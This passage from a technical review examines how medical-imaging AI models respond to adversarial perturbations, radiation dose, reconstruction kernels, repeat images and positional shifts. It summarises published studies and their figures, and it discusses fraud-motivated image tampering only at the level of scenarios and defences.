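One-step perturbations too small to see changed the confidence rating in up to 75% of cases. A slower method that searches for the smallest effective change succeeded in 52% of cases for the rating and 55% for the position. After adversarial training on the rating task, the slower method's success rate fell to 7%, or to 13% when the training also covered the position. Agreement with human readers did not measurably change at any dose.

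This is the clearest counterexample to the trade-off that Mouton and colleagues found. One possible reason is that the labels were human ratings of the same images, so patterns that people cannot see were less useful for predicting them. The task was also very simple compared with diagnosing patients.

Balli and colleagues then compared 93 measures of brightness and texture before and after the perturbations. Overall brightness hardly changed, but when a one-step perturbation changed the rating, cluster shade, a measure of local texture, rose by about 35%. The observer evidently depended on fine texture. This matters to physicists who want to use the observer to compare doses, because dose and reconstruction both alter the texture of CT noise.

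### Whether it matters in a clinic

Researchers who see a real threat point first to financial motives. Finlayson and colleagues cite an estimate that medical fraud in the United States cost as much as $272 billion in 2011. They imagine an insurer that pays for skin surgery only if a model confirms the diagnosis, and a dishonest dermatologist who alters borderline images so that the model always confirms it. Because experts disagree about borderline cases, a reviewer would have trouble proving that anything was wrong. An insurer could also alter images so that the model rejects the diagnosis, and a drug company could alter the scans that decide whether its trial succeeded.

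Attackers may have little trouble getting access to images. Bortsova and colleagues cite an investigation that found more than 45 million medical images openly accessible on over 2,000 unprotected servers in 67 countries. A dishonest clinic or company would not need to break in, since it already handles the images.

These concerns rest mostly on scenarios. Finlayson and colleagues call theirs hypothetical, Bortsova and colleagues write about what could happen in the future, and documented attacks of this kind on working clinical models seem to be rare. Someone who can alter an image file can often also change a billing code, edit the report or submit another patient's scan, none of which takes any knowledge of neural networks. Finlayson and colleagues reply that swapped scans are easier to catch, because retinas, bones and skin are nearly as distinctive as fingerprints and software can compare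 a new image with the patient's earlier ones. An adversarial perturbation leaves those features intact, but that is an advantage only where someone makes the comparison.

Angelakis and Gomez-Barrero (2026), in *Extending ZACH-ViT to Robust Medical Imaging*, consider compression, blur, noise and differences between scanners much more likely to cause failures than adversarial perturbations. They trained four small models on 50 images per class for seven MedMNIST tasks. The model with the best average rank on corrupted images kept 92% of its clean-image performance on them, but only 18% to 23% under adversarial perturbations. A different model ranked first under the strongest adversarial perturbations.

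A third position, which Balli and colleagues' study represents, uses the perturbation to measure the direction in which a model is most sensitive. Comparing the altered image with the original can then reveal which patterns the model depends on. This is useful even if nobody ever attacks a hospital. But it does not estimate how often a model will fail in routine use, and the PneumoniaMNIST result is a reason not to read it that way.

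For most hospitals, the second and third positions seem the better guide. Ordinary differences in image quality affect every patient, so they are worth testing first, and a perturbation test can help explain why a model fails those tests. Worst-case perturbations matter more where a model's output directly triggers a payment or decides a drug trial, because someone then has a reason to cheat. For such cases, Finlayson and colleagues suggest a defence that does not depend on the network. The scanner stores a digital fingerprint of each image at capture, and any later change to the file means the fingerprint no longer matches. This would expose a swapped scan as well as an adversarial perturbation, but not something placed in front of the lens before capture.

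## Effects of dose, scanner settings and image quality on diagnostic models

Hospitals routinely vary the dose, scanner settings and image quality. Studies seem to disagree about how much this affects diagnostic networks. Cutting the dose of a chest X-ray to a quarter barely affected one group of networks, but when the same CT scans were reconstructed more sharply, a commercial product flagged fewer than half as many of the patients with an important lung nodule. Most of the disagreement comes from differences in what the noise looks like and how much of it remains when the image reaches the network.

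### How clinical noise differs from benchmark noise

Benchmarks often draw the noise for each pixel independently from the same Gaussian distribution, whatever the image shows. *Assessing VLM Reliability for Medical Image Quality Evaluation Under Corruption and Bias* (2026) describes MediMeta-C, a test collection that applies the same seven corruptions, including Gaussian noise and isolated wrong pixels, to blood cell images, mammograms, chest X-rays and retinal images.

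The noise in a real X-ray or CT image depends on how many photons get through the patient. If the scanner sends I₀ photons along a ray, the detector counts on average

I = I₀ · e^(−p),

where p measures how much the tissue along the ray absorbs. CT software recovers p as ln(I₀/I) and computes the image from such values for many directions. The count varies by about √I, so the error in p is about

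√I / I = 1/√I.

Suppose I₀ is 10,000 and one photon in 100 gets through. The detector counts about 100 photons, and the error in p is about 0.10. At a quarter of the dose, it counts about 25, and the error is about 0.20. Along a ray where one photon in ten gets through, the error is about 0.03 at full dose and 0.06 at a quarter of the dose. Cutting the dose to a quarter therefore doubles the noise everywhere, but rays through dense parts of the body, such as the shoulders, start with more noise.

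Each ray crosses many pixels, so an error in measuring one ray affects all of them, and the noise in neighbouring pixels is correlated. The reconstruction kernel shapes the texture of this noise. A sharp kernel strengthens high spatial frequencies, which makes both small edges and fine-grained noise more visible, while a smooth kernel weakens both. *Assessing the influence of kernel selection on chest computed tomography image quality* notes that studies tend to prefer sharp kernels for assessing lung nodules, but that computer-aided detection has worked better with smooth ones.

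*Task-Based CT Protocol Optimization Using Reinforcement Learning and Virtual Imaging Trials* (2026) compares the effects of tube current and reconstruction kernel in simulated scans of 63 patients. Lowering the tube current to a sixth reduced a lesion's detectability, a measure of how clearly it stands out from the noise, by 60%. The square-root law predicts almost the same reduction, 1 − √(1/6) = 59%. Switching to a sharper kernel at the same dose reduced detectability by 32%. These figures describe the images, and a network's performance may change by more or less.

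### Lower doses with little effect

Erenstein, Krijnen and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Simulated Dose Reduction on the Performance of Artificial Intelligence*, trained 14 convolutional networks on chest X-rays, one for each combination of seven findings and two image sizes. They tested the networks at simulated doses of 50% and 25%, and AUROC changed by less than 0.005 on average. The largest change they report is 0.014, although their table shows a slightly larger fall for pneumonia, from 0.777 to 0.760. Six of the 28 comparisons were statistically significant, and one was an improvement for lung lesions, from 0.734 to 0.748.

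Lowering the dose probably had little effect on the networks because they received very small images, of 254 × 305 or 127 × 152 pixels. Averaging each block of 10 × 10 pixels into one cuts independent noise to a tenth, and correlated noise by less. The decibel figures that Erenstein and colleagues give for four images suggest that shrinking made the noise added at a quarter of the dose about seven times weaker at the larger size and nine times weaker at the smaller one. The dose cut still makes the noise in the shrunken images stronger, but very little noise remains. The networks given the smaller images were also steadier, with an average AUROC change of 0.002 against 0.005. At the lower dose, the simulation added more noise than real exposures of a test object had shown, so the test probably did not understate the noise.

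Shrinking removes fine detail along with the noise. The fracture networks were steady, but their AUROC was only about 0.73 even at full dose.

*Deep learning models to predict mammographic density* (Squires, Mackenzie and colleagues, 2026) compared networks' performance on mammograms at the standard dose and at a simulated tenth of that dose. The networks estimate how much of a breast is dense tissue, on a scale from 0 to 100, from images shrunk to 640 × 512 pixels. After training on both doses, the best network had a typical error against expert readers of 8.26 points at the standard dose and 8.27 at the low dose. Density is a property of the whole breast, so a network can average the noise over a large area.

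The same network's predictions for standard-dose and low-dose mammograms typically differed by 3.79 points on 294 real pairs, compared with 1.91 points on simulated pairs. The women in the real pairs were younger, which may explain part of the gap, but simulated doses may also make networks look more stable than they are.

A small test of a lung-nodule detector in *Beyond Benchmarks* (Soliman, 2026) suggests that noise sometimes harms detection less than thick slices do. On 21 CT scans, the detector found 57 of 126 nodules at the original dose and 52 at a simulated quarter dose. When Soliman instead thickened the slices to 5 mm, the detector found only 33. Averaging over a thicker slice reduces noise but also mixes a small nodule with the lung tissue above and below. The simulated noise was independent from pixel to pixel, so the test may understate the effect of real CT noise.

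### Small targets and very low doses

Lymph nodes are small, and networks that outline them usually work at the scan's full resolution. In *Analysis of deep learning-based segmentation of lymph nodes*, Bloom, Mathai and colleagues (2025) tested two such U-Net-type networks on 61 CT scans with 4,878 nodes. One was trained only on full-dose scans and the other on scans at all the tested doses. The dose simulation reproduced the texture of each scan's noise as well as its strength. The table gives the share of nodes that each network found.

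| Dose | Trained on full dose only | Trained on all doses |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 83.8% | 84.6% |
| 50% | 82.6% | 84.3% |
| 25% | 79.1% | 83.1% |
| 10% | 70.4% | 79.0% |
| 5% | 60.0% | 73.8% |

Both networks lost less than five percentage points when the dose was cut to as little as a quarter. Below that the losses grew quickly, and training on low-dose scans prevented more than half of them. For the network without such training, the overlap with the experts' outlines (1 is perfect) fell from 0.82 to 0.68 for nodes of 3 to 8 mm, but only from 0.79 to 0.76 for larger ones. Its false alarms also fell, from 1,692 to 766. The network reported fewer nodes of every kind, so a lower operating threshold might recover some of the missed ones.

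Ahmadyar, Kamali-Asl and colleagues (2025), in *Automated pulmonary nodule classification from low-dose CT images using ERBNet*, report a much steeper fall. Their network distinguished lung nodules from lookalikes with 97.0% accuracy at full dose, 63.0% at 60% of the dose and 60.0% at 10%. Noise alone is unlikely to explain this fall, because accuracy was almost the same at the two reduced doses even though noise rises from 1.3 times its full-dose level at 60% of the dose to 3.2 times at 10%.

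Unlike the full-dose images, all the simulated images had gone through an extra round of projection and reconstruction, and the network may have reacted to that difference. A network trained at 10% of the dose also failed on the full-dose images, with an accuracy of 57.5%, although those images were the cleanest in the study. Networks trained and tested at the same reduced dose reached 90.0% to 93.8%.

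At extremely low doses, the reconstruction method can determine whether software works. In *Application of a pulmonary nodule detection program using AI technology*, a program found none of the artificial nodules in a test object at the lowest dose when the scanner used filtered back-projection, the classical method. Radiologists found 62.5% of them in the same images. With neural-network reconstruction, the program found up to 75%.

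### When the kernel changes the answer

The largest kernel effect comes from a commercial lung-screening product. Mao, Heuvelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence as an independent reader of risk-dominant lung nodules*, ran it on several reconstructions of CT scans from 300 people. In 111 of them, two radiologists had identified a nodule that determines the follow-up, defined as the non-calcified nodule with the largest solid part. For the same patients, dose and slice thickness, the product reported such a nodule in 77.5% of the 111 scans with a medium-soft kernel (D45f) but in only 31.5% with a sharp kernel (B80f).

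The sharp kernel hardly affected the product's convolutional networks, which find the nodules. They detected 87.4% of the radiologists' nodules with the medium-soft kernel and 82.0% with the sharp one, a difference that could be chance. The product failed when it labelled the nodules by type. Mao and colleagues could compare 62 nodules under the sharp kernel, and the product labelled 46 of them as calcified when they were solid and uncalcified. It then ignored those 46 when deciding whether a scan contained a nodule that mattered.

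The product sorts nodules into solid, part-solid and nonsolid with a random forest, which combines many decision trees, using five measures of brightness and texture. A sharp kernel can exaggerate the brightness of a small nodule's edge, which may have made the nodules look as dense as calcium. Mao and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it fits the errors with a soft kernel, where the product labelled 16 of 53 nodules as nonsolid (hazy) when the radiologists had called them solid. The radiologists had judged the nodule types using the medium-soft kernel, which favours that kernel somewhat in the comparison but is unlikely to explain a gap of 46 percentage points.

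The choice of reconstruction kernel can also alter a model's measurements. Soliman (2026), in *Acquisition state behaves as a structured, measurable variable governing lung-nodule AI*, compared soft and sharp reconstructions of the same scans. The detector was equally confident with both, but its diameters for 155 nodules differed by an average of 0.27 mm. This moved 5.2% of the nodules across the 6 or 8 mm thresholds at which guidelines change the follow-up. In a larger group of scans, 12% of nodules measuring 6 to 10 mm crossed a threshold, while no larger nodules did. Some nodules moved up a category and others moved down.

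Soliman then simulated one change at a time. Added noise lowered the detector's confidence, mostly for nodules under 6 mm, but did not change the measured diameters. Changing the kernel shifted the diameters but not the confidence. A simulated kernel change can exaggerate some effects and understate others. Here it shifted diameters by about 1 mm, nearly four times as much as the real change, but altered fine texture only about an eighth as much.

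Changing the reconstruction kernel shifted the detector's internal features in nearly the same direction on scanners from four manufacturers, so the effect is probably not specific to one manufacturer. However, the kernel label stored with a scan is unreliable. In scans of a test object, reconstructions with clearly different noise had the same label, "STANDARD".

### How an unchanged average can hide changed patients

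Suppose a model calls 200 of 1,000 cases positive at full dose. At a lower dose, 40 of the negative answers turn positive and 40 of the positive answers turn negative. The number of positives is

200 + 40 − 40 = 200,

exactly as before. Yet 80 patients have a different answer, a flip rate of 8%, and one in five of the patients whom the model first flagged has lost the flag. In general, if a answers turn positive and b turn negative, the count changes by a − b, but a + b patients are affected.

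Sensitivity can hide changes in the same way. If the model finds 80 of 100 diseased patients, then misses ten of those and finds ten others, its sensitivity is still 80%. AUROC can also stay the same while individual scores change. The small AUROC changes in the chest X-ray study therefore do not show how many patients would have received a different result.

In *Influence of CT dose reduction on AI-driven malignancy estimation*, Peters, Solomon and colleagues (2023) tested a commercial convolutional network that scores the risk of malignancy from 1 to 10. They used 196 nodules, almost all of them proven cancers. At a simulated quarter of the dose, the mean score fell only from 8.5 to 8.4, but 13 nodules changed risk group, eight to a lower group and five to a higher one.

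At 5% of the dose, 22 nodules moved down and seven moved up, and the share in the highest risk group fell from 58.2% to 52.0%. With a threshold of 4, which doctors could use to rule out cancer, the network still caught 94.4% of the nodules, compared with 95.9% at full dose. Most of the cancers scored far above 4, so the noise seldom pushed them below it.

An average can also hide a larger drop in performance for one group of patients. For an enlarged mediastinum (the space between the lungs), one of Erenstein and colleagues' networks had an overall AUROC of 0.849 at full dose and 0.837 at a quarter of that dose. Among X-rays taken from behind, the usual view for patients who can stand, it fell from 0.779 to 0.717. AUROC often varied more with the view than with the dose. For an enlarged heart, the AUROC at full dose was 0.859 for X-rays taken from behind and 0.681 for those taken from the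 front, which is common for patients too ill to stand.

### Features that reveal the dose

Changing the radiation dose can alter a network's features without altering its diagnosis. In *Impact of CT dose on AI performance*, Martín Asiain, Amirian and colleagues (2026) scanned a 3D-printed liver on 13 scanners from four manufacturers, at five real doses from 1 to 14 mGy. The printed liver contained normal tissue, cysts, a metastasis and a hemangioma, a benign growth of blood vessels.

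They computed four types of features for each region. Radiomics uses fixed formulas for brightness and texture. The other features came from a small convolutional network, from the transformer part of SwinUNETR, and from CT-FM, a large general-purpose (foundation) model that had learned from 148,000 CT scans. To measure stability across doses, they used the intraclass correlation coefficient,

ICC = (B − E)/B,

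where B is the variation between the regions and scanners and E is the variation left over after allowing for the average effect of each dose. A value near 1 means a stable feature. They also trained a classifier to guess the dose from the features, where chance is about 20%.

| Features | Mean ICC | Dose guessed correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Radiomics | 0.836 | 52% |
| Small convolutional network | 0.842 | 59% |
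| SwinUNETR | 0.953 | 38% |
| CT-FM | 0.935 | 65% |

CT-FM's features were among the most stable, yet they also revealed the dose best. Both can be true because this version of the ICC is unaffected by a constant offset. If a lower dose raised a feature by 0.1 in every region on every scanner, the ICC would still be 1, but the feature would reveal the dose.

Martín Asiain and colleagues then trained classifiers to recognise the tissues at one dose and tested them at the others. With CT-FM's features, accuracy was nearly perfect for every combination, even between 14 and 1 mGy. This can happen if one feature depends on the tissue and another on the dose, because a classifier can then give the dose feature a weight of zero without losing accuracy. The small convolutional network also had nearly perfect accuracy despite its low ICC, while SwinUNETR, which had the highest ICC, lost accuracy when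 trained at a high dose and tested at a low one. A high ICC is therefore weak evidence that a diagnosis will stay the same.

The task was easy on the liver model because its anatomy never varied. On 140 patient scans, which are a harder test, CT-FM's features identified organs with 96.5% accuracy, compared with 81.8% for SwinUNETR's. The doses of those scans were unknown, so the result is stronger evidence of CT-FM's general performance than of its resistance to low doses.

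### Benchmarks with medical corruptions

Dose and kernel matter only for some kinds of image. *MedMNIST-C* (Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig, 2024) presents the collection of corrupted images that Mouton and colleagues used, with corruptions chosen to suit each of 12 data sets. Tissue slides get air bubbles and stain deposits, ultrasound gets speckle, and skin images get the dark corners that a dermatoscope leaves. The table shows balanced accuracy, averaged over all the data sets.

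| Model | Clean images | Corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 75.4% | 56.2% |
| DenseNet121 | 79.8% | 59.4% |
| VGG16 | 80.5% | 65.9% |
| ViT-B (vision transformer) | 78.9% | 72.0% |

These losses are far larger than those in the chest X-ray study, even though the images were only 224 × 224 pixels. The averages cover five levels of severity and include compression, blur and changes in brightness, so they are weak evidence about the effect of dose. Shrinking an image beforehand does not protect against changes in brightness.

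Di Salvo and colleagues also added the corruptions to the training images of a smaller network, ResNet18. This raised its average AUROC on corrupted images from 0.841 to 0.933. When they left the tested category of corruption out of training, the gain fell from 0.092 to 0.040, about the same as the gain from a standard set of generic image changes (0.039). Developers therefore gain most by training on the kinds of damage found in a hospital's images.

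*MedFM-Robust* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) extended such tests to medical foundation models, using 40 types of image damage. In models that outline organs and lesions, the damage reduced overlap with the correct outline by an average of 0.025 when all the model's weights had been updated for the task, and by 0.048 when the model had been adapted with LoRA, which saves computation by training only a small set of added weights. Performance fell most on endoscopy images and least on brain MRI.

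Cui and colleagues stress that nine of the 15 most damaging corruptions for outlining were specific to medical imaging. That count is weak evidence that medical corruptions do more harm than generic ones, because the outlining tests used only 19 types of corruption. Their detailed results are mixed. For one fully trained model, medical corruptions did more harm than generic ones on skin and eye images but less on brain MRI and endoscopy.

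Performance depended even more on the task than on the type of image damage. After LoRA training, MedGemma, a medical vision-language model, marked the right area of an image in 65.4% of cases, but in only 22.3% when the images were damaged. Its caption score, which counts words shared with a reference text, hardly changed.

### Conditions that predict a large effect

The size of the target explains much of the difference between the dose studies. Suppose a lesion covers n pixels and is brighter than its surroundings by c, and the noise is independent with standard deviation σ. Averaged over the lesion, the noise is σ/√n, so the lesion stands out by a factor of

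c√n/σ.

If a lesion's contrast c is half the noise per pixel σ, a lesion of 4 × 4 pixels has a signal-to-noise ratio of 2, and one of 40 × 40 pixels has a ratio of 20. At a quarter of the dose, the ratios fall to 1 and 10, so the small lesion is hard to tell from a random fluctuation but the large one is still obvious. Correlated noise lowers both ratios.

Lowering the dose should reduce a model's accuracy most when the model looks for findings only a few pixels wide at full resolution. The risk is greatest below about a quarter of the usual dose and when the developer trained the model only on full-dose images. Accuracy should change little for large findings on heavily downsampled images.

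A new reconstruction kernel can do serious harm at any dose if the product measures brightness, texture or size and then applies a fixed limit. The lung-screening product used such a limit to separate solid from calcified nodules. Patients whose measurements are close to the limit are again most at risk.

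## Whether the same patient gets the same answer twice

A clinic can test a model's stability by taking two images of the same patient during one visit and comparing the model's answers. Researchers call agreement between these answers repeatability. In the second image, the content has shifted and turned a little, the lighting or the patient's breathing has changed, and the noise is new. Because these changes happen together, repeat images show how often an answer changes in practice but cannot isolate the effect of a shift. To isolate it, an experimenter has to take one image and change only its position.

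### Repeat photographs of moles

Young, Fernandez and colleagues (2021), in *Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness*, trained convolutional networks to tell melanomas from ordinary moles. Their main model performed about as well as dermatologists, including 14 who judged 101 lesions sent to a San Francisco veterans' hospital for remote diagnosis. For these lesions, the researchers set the threshold for calling a lesion melanoma at a probability of 20.9%, where the model was as sensitive as the dermatologists.

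The hospital had several photographs from the same visit for 79 of the lesions. For 24 of the 79 (30%), the model gave different answers for different photographs of the same lesion. With so few lesions, the true share could be from about 20% to 41%. Clinics usually photograph a lesion from several angles and magnifications, with and without a dermoscope (a magnifier with its own light), so these images could differ much more than the nurse's two pictures of the mole. The 30% is a reasonable guide for a clinic that submits whichever picture it has, but it is probably too high for two nearly identical pictures.

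Young and colleagues also altered single photographs by rotating them, mirroring them, or changing their brightness or contrast. At least one of these changes moved the score across the threshold for 16 of the 101 lesions. Across all their test sets, the share ranged from 6.5% to 22%. The median change in the score was only 0.014. The networks had trained on images altered in the same ways. Young and colleagues suggest that this gave incomplete protection because training covers only some of the infinitely many possible rotations.

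Averaging the scores from several altered copies of an image did not raise the model's AUROC. However, AUROC is calculated by comparing scores between different patients, so this result does not show whether averaging would have made the answers for each lesion agree more often.

Software can have similar accuracy on two cameras and still give different answers for the same lesion. *Effectiveness of an image analyzing AI-based Digital Health Technology* reports tests of skin-cancer software on nearly the same lesions with three phones. For basal cell carcinoma, sensitivity was 94% to 96% with every phone. Specificity, the share of lesions without this cancer that the software cleared, was 41.6% with one phone and 54.5% with another. The answers from these two phones must therefore have differed for at least 13% of the lesions without this cancer, and possibly for many more, because changes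 in opposite directions cancel out.

### Repeat photographs of the cervix

A larger test comes from a screening programme in Lusaka, which Parham, Egemen and colleagues (2023) describe in *Validation in Zambia of a cervical screening strategy*. Nurses took three smartphone photographs of each woman's cervix in one visit. A deep-learning classifier called automated visual evaluation (AVE) then labelled each photograph as normal, indeterminate, or precancer or cancer. The table compares AVE's labels for the first two photographs of each of 920 women.

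| First photograph | Second: normal | Second: indeterminate | Second: precancer or cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 377 | 67 | 15 |
| Indeterminate | 56 | 175 | 33 |
| Precancer or cancer | 8 | 19 | 170 |

The two answers agreed for 722 women (79%). Only 23 women (2.5%) moved between normal and precancer. But if a clinic treated only the women in the highest class, using the second photograph instead of the first would add 48 women to that group and remove 27, changing the decision for 75 women (8%).

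The indeterminate class is a buffer, because a score has to cross two boundaries to get from normal to precancer. It is also the least stable class. Of the women whose first photograph was classified as indeterminate, 66% had the same result on the second, compared with 82% for normal and 86% for precancer or cancer.

These figures describe the classifier after retraining. When Parham and colleagues first applied it to images from this type of phone, which were not in its training data, it was hardly better than guessing. Retraining it with added photographs from 40 local women per class was enough to make it work.

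Ahmed, Egemen and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing generalizability of an AI-based visual test for cervical cancer screening*, tested an AVE classifier on smartphone images from six other countries and retrained it with increasing numbers of women from the new data. In every version they report, at most 2.4% of image pairs disagreed by two classes, but between 28% and 66% of classifications were wrong. The version with the most errors had no two-class disagreements, so high repeatability, like high consistency, means little without accuracy.

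### Monte Carlo dropout

In *Improving the repeatability of deep learning models with Monte Carlo dropout* (Lemay, Hoebel and colleagues, 2022), a network scored two photographs of the same precancerous cervix, taken on the same day, at 0.01 and 0.98. Lemay and colleagues tried to reduce such differences with dropout, which sets randomly chosen feature maps to zero at each training step so that the network does not rely too heavily on any one of them.

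Software normally switches dropout off after training. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on, runs the same image through the network N times with a different random selection removed each time, and averages the scores:

s(x) = (1/N) · Σ f_k(x),

where f_k is the network without the k-th selection. Lemay and colleagues used 50 runs and removed each feature map with a probability of 10% or 20%.

Averaging helps most near the boundary between classes, where an ordinary network can give two similar photographs scores close to 0 and 1. Each thinned network puts the boundary in a slightly different place. Suppose 27 of the 50 give the first photograph a score near 1, 23 do so for the second, and the rest give scores near 0. The averages are then about 0.54 and 0.46, a difference of 0.08 instead of almost 1. With a threshold of 0.50, the two photographs would still get different answers.

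Lemay and colleagues tested the method on four tasks. For the two-class models, the table gives the accuracy and the share of patients whose images received different answers.

| Task | Images compared | Disagreement, ordinary | Disagreement, Monte Carlo | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee arthritis | An X-ray and its mirror image | 5% | 2% | 95% | 95% |
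| Cervical precancer | Two photographs from one session | 23% | 13% | 73% | 75% |
| Breast density | Different mammogram views | 22% | 19% | 84% | 85% |
| Eye disease in premature babies | Different parts of the retina | 31% | 25% | 81% | 85% |

Only the cervical photographs are strictly repeat images. The eye test was especially hard because the networks had trained on just one of the three views.

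More than about 20 runs brought no further gain. Part of the improvement came from training with dropout, which made networks steadier even with a single run. The method did not reliably help networks that predict severity as a continuous number, and for the eye disease it raised such a network's disagreement from 16% to 47%. Lemay and colleagues trained each model only once, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

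The same image file can also receive two different scores if the software draws new random selections each time. For scores between 0 and 1, the standard deviation of an average over 50 runs is at most 0.5/√50, or about 0.07. Using the same 50 selections for every image avoids this variation. Language models that read images can also vary from run to run. In *Hierarchical Reasoning Gates for Multimodal Large Language Models in Dental Image Interpretation*, two runs agreed on 52.5% to 100% of cases, depending on the question and the prompt.

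### Chest images with high repeatability

Other studies found much better agreement. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2019), in *Short-term Reproducibility of Pulmonary Nodule and Mass Detection in Chest Radiographs*, used pairs of chest X-rays from 121 patients, taken within a week of each other. Radiologists had confirmed that the disease had not changed. Let a be the number of nodules found on both X-rays, b the number found only on the first, and c the number found only on the second. The measure of agreement was

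2a / (2a + b + c).

Agreement between readings of paired X-rays was between 94% and 98% for four convolutional detectors and between 95% and 97% for two experienced radiologists. The radiologists read both X-rays of each pair in one session, which may have raised their agreement. Consistent readings were also fairly easy to achieve because about two thirds of the nodules and masses were at least 30 mm wide. The measure excludes nodules that a reader or detector missed both times.

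Agreement depends strongly on the finding. At the same hospital, Cho, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Reproducibility of abnormality detection on chest radiographs using convolutional neural network*, trained one of these detector designs to recognise five findings. Agreement was 97% for fluid around the lungs but only 74% for consolidation, where fluid or pus fills part of the lung. For nodules it was 83%, although the same design had reached 98% when used to detect nodules alone. Findings that the detector recognised more often were also more repeatable. One likely reason is that easily recognised findings tend to score well above the operating threshold. Some of these figures are rough because each finding other than nodules had only 12 to 67 pairs.

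The largest study of repeat scans is *Repeatability of AI-quantified incidental findings on lung cancer screening CT scans* (Bunk, Bruins Slot and colleagues, 2026). It covers 1,436 participants in NELSON, a Dutch-Belgian lung-screening trial, who had two low-dose CT scans an average of 85 days apart. Commercial software from Siemens measured the aorta, the calcium in the coronary arteries, the vertebrae and the extent of emphysema. The widest diameter of the ascending aorta differed by an average of 0.8 mm between scans, and vertebral heights by 0.3 to 0.4 mm. The intraclass correlation coefficient was above 0.9 for most measurements.

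The test conditions favoured the software. Each person's two scans came from the same scanner with the same reconstruction settings, and Bunk and colleagues removed measurements when a visual check found that the software had outlined the organ badly. This excluded 0.5% to 6.6% of pairs, depending on the measurement. Several of the authors work for Siemens. However, any real change in the body over the 85 days would have made the software look less repeatable than it was.

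### Why a measurement can be steadier than a class

The software's results on the same NELSON scans look less repeatable when its measurements are turned into diagnoses. Bunk and colleagues counted an ascending aorta wider than 45 mm as dilated. The two scans gave the same classification for 97.6% of people, but mostly because few people had a dilated aorta. The published percentages imply that about 60 people were classified as having one on the first scan, and that roughly 20 of them were not on the second.

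The measurement error explains this. Repeated measurements of the same person's aorta had a standard deviation w of about 0.9 mm. If the true diameter is d millimetres below the limit and the errors follow a bell curve, each scan exceeds the limit with probability p = Φ(−d/w), and two scans disagree with probability

2p(1 − p).

The chance that the same person gets two different answers is 50% if their aortic diameter is exactly at the limit, 23% if it is 1 mm below and less than 0.1% if it is 3 mm below. The average diameter was 38.4 mm, so most people were unlikely to get different answers. Among the few with a dilated aorta, many were close to the limit.

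The ICC does not reflect this problem because it does not depend on the 45 mm limit. A measurement error of 0.9 mm and a standard deviation of 3.9 mm between people give an ICC of roughly 1 − 0.9²/3.9² = 0.95, close to the published 0.94.

A person's two coronary calcium measurements typically differed by almost 30%, but the ICC was still 0.93 because calcium varies so much between people. When Bunk and colleagues sorted people into four groups, from no calcium to severe, 27% changed group between measurements, nearly always to an adjacent one. A clinic can avoid some of these changes by reporting the measurement with its uncertainty. Two measurements of the same aorta should differ by less than 2.5 mm in 95% of cases, so a change from 44 to 46 mm is weak evidence of growth.

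Errors at the edge of an organ also have little effect on its measured volume when the organ contains many thousands of pixels. Small structures don't have this advantage. *Deep learning models for deriving optimised measures of fat and muscle mass* compared 19 networks on repeat MRI scans. The volume of the largest muscle group varied by about 2% between scans, and that of a much smaller group by about 23%. For fat around the internal organs, the variation was about 10% with convolutional networks and 14% with transformers.

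### Medical tests that change only the position

Lemay and colleagues cite a chest X-ray study in which blurring or sharpening the images changed the results more than moving them did. Other experiments have measured the effect of position alone.

*Analyzing to discover origins of CNNs and ViT architectures in medical images* tested six networks on chest X-rays by comparing each network's answers on five findings for two randomly shifted copies of every X-ray, each missing at most 7% of the image. Average consistency was 0.895 for networks that combine convolutions with the attention layers of transformers, 0.889 for convolutional networks and 0.869 for transformers. The paper's text nevertheless ranks convolutional networks first.

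The differences between these groups are small compared with the uncertainty. The two transformers also differed from each other, with DeiT at a consistency of 0.84 and Swin at 0.90, slightly above both convolutional networks. The results therefore do not support choosing a network by family. Shifts affected all the networks, changing about one answer in ten on average.

In radiotherapy, a transformer was more stable than a convolutional network. *Robustness of Transformer-Based Fluence Map Prediction Under Clinically Realistic Perturbations* (2026) tested networks that predict how the strength of a radiation beam should vary across its width. The best transformer's results hardly changed when the patient's shift increased from 3 to 5 mm. The convolutional network's maps scored about as well on a standard measure of image similarity, but its largest errors in delivered energy were noticeably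 higher. Rotations degraded every network's results more than shifts did.

Lung-nodule software often cuts out a small block of the CT scan around the nodule, so an error in locating the nodule shifts the input to the next network. In *HSV-Net*, moving the block's centre at random reduced the overlap between the network's outline and the correct one by 0.8 percentage points when the shifts had a standard deviation of 2 mm, and by 3.1 points when it was 6 mm. *Deep learning for lung cancer prognostication* reports a similar test of a network that predicts survival from a block centred on the tumour. After random changes to the centre, the rank correlation between predictions was 0.88, so some patients changed places in the ranking, but the AUROC varied little, with a standard deviation of 0.014. The same network was fairly consistent on real repeat scans, with an ICC of 0.91 for 32 patients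 scanned twice within 15 minutes.

Large scans raise a related problem, because software often divides them into overlapping tiles to save memory, then joins the results. Reina, Panchumarthy and colleagues (2020) studied this in *Systematic Evaluation of Image Tiling Adverse Effects on Deep Learning Semantic Segmentation*, using U-Nets that outline brain tumours on MRI. They moved a tile by one or two pixels and compared the outlines where the old and new tiles overlapped. The outlines differed along the tumour's border, which matters most when a surgeon or radiotherapist plans a safety margin.

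Removing the zero padding did not solve the problem. Two-pixel shifts also changed the result, which can be expected because Reina and colleagues' network has four pooling layers, each with a stride of two, for a total stride of 16. The change surprised them because the stride of each individual layer is two.

How the software joined the tiles also mattered. If three tiles give a pixel tumour probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.4, their average is 0.57, which rounds up to "tumour". Rounding first gives 1, 0 and 0, which average 0.33. With a network that processes each slice separately, the overlap with the experts' outlines was 0.860 when Reina and colleagues averaged first, 0.900 when they rounded first, and 0.874 when the network processed the whole slice at once. With a three-dimensional network, all three methods gave between 0.897 and 0.899. Reina and colleagues suggest that the neighbouring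 slices gave the three-dimensional network enough context to make the tiling less important.

### When position is part of the diagnosis

A model should still take into account where a nodule lies relative to nearby anatomy. Perifissural nodules lie on or next to a fissure, one of the thin boundaries between the lobes of the lung. According to *Evaluation of a novel deep learning–based classifier for perifissural nodules*, they are benign and need no follow-up. Using a model that cannot recognise where such a nodule lies could lead to unnecessary scans for a healthy person. *Relationship between pulmonary nodule malignancy and surrounding pleurae, airways and vessels* (2021) argues more broadly that a nodule's surroundings can add evidence about whether it is cancer.

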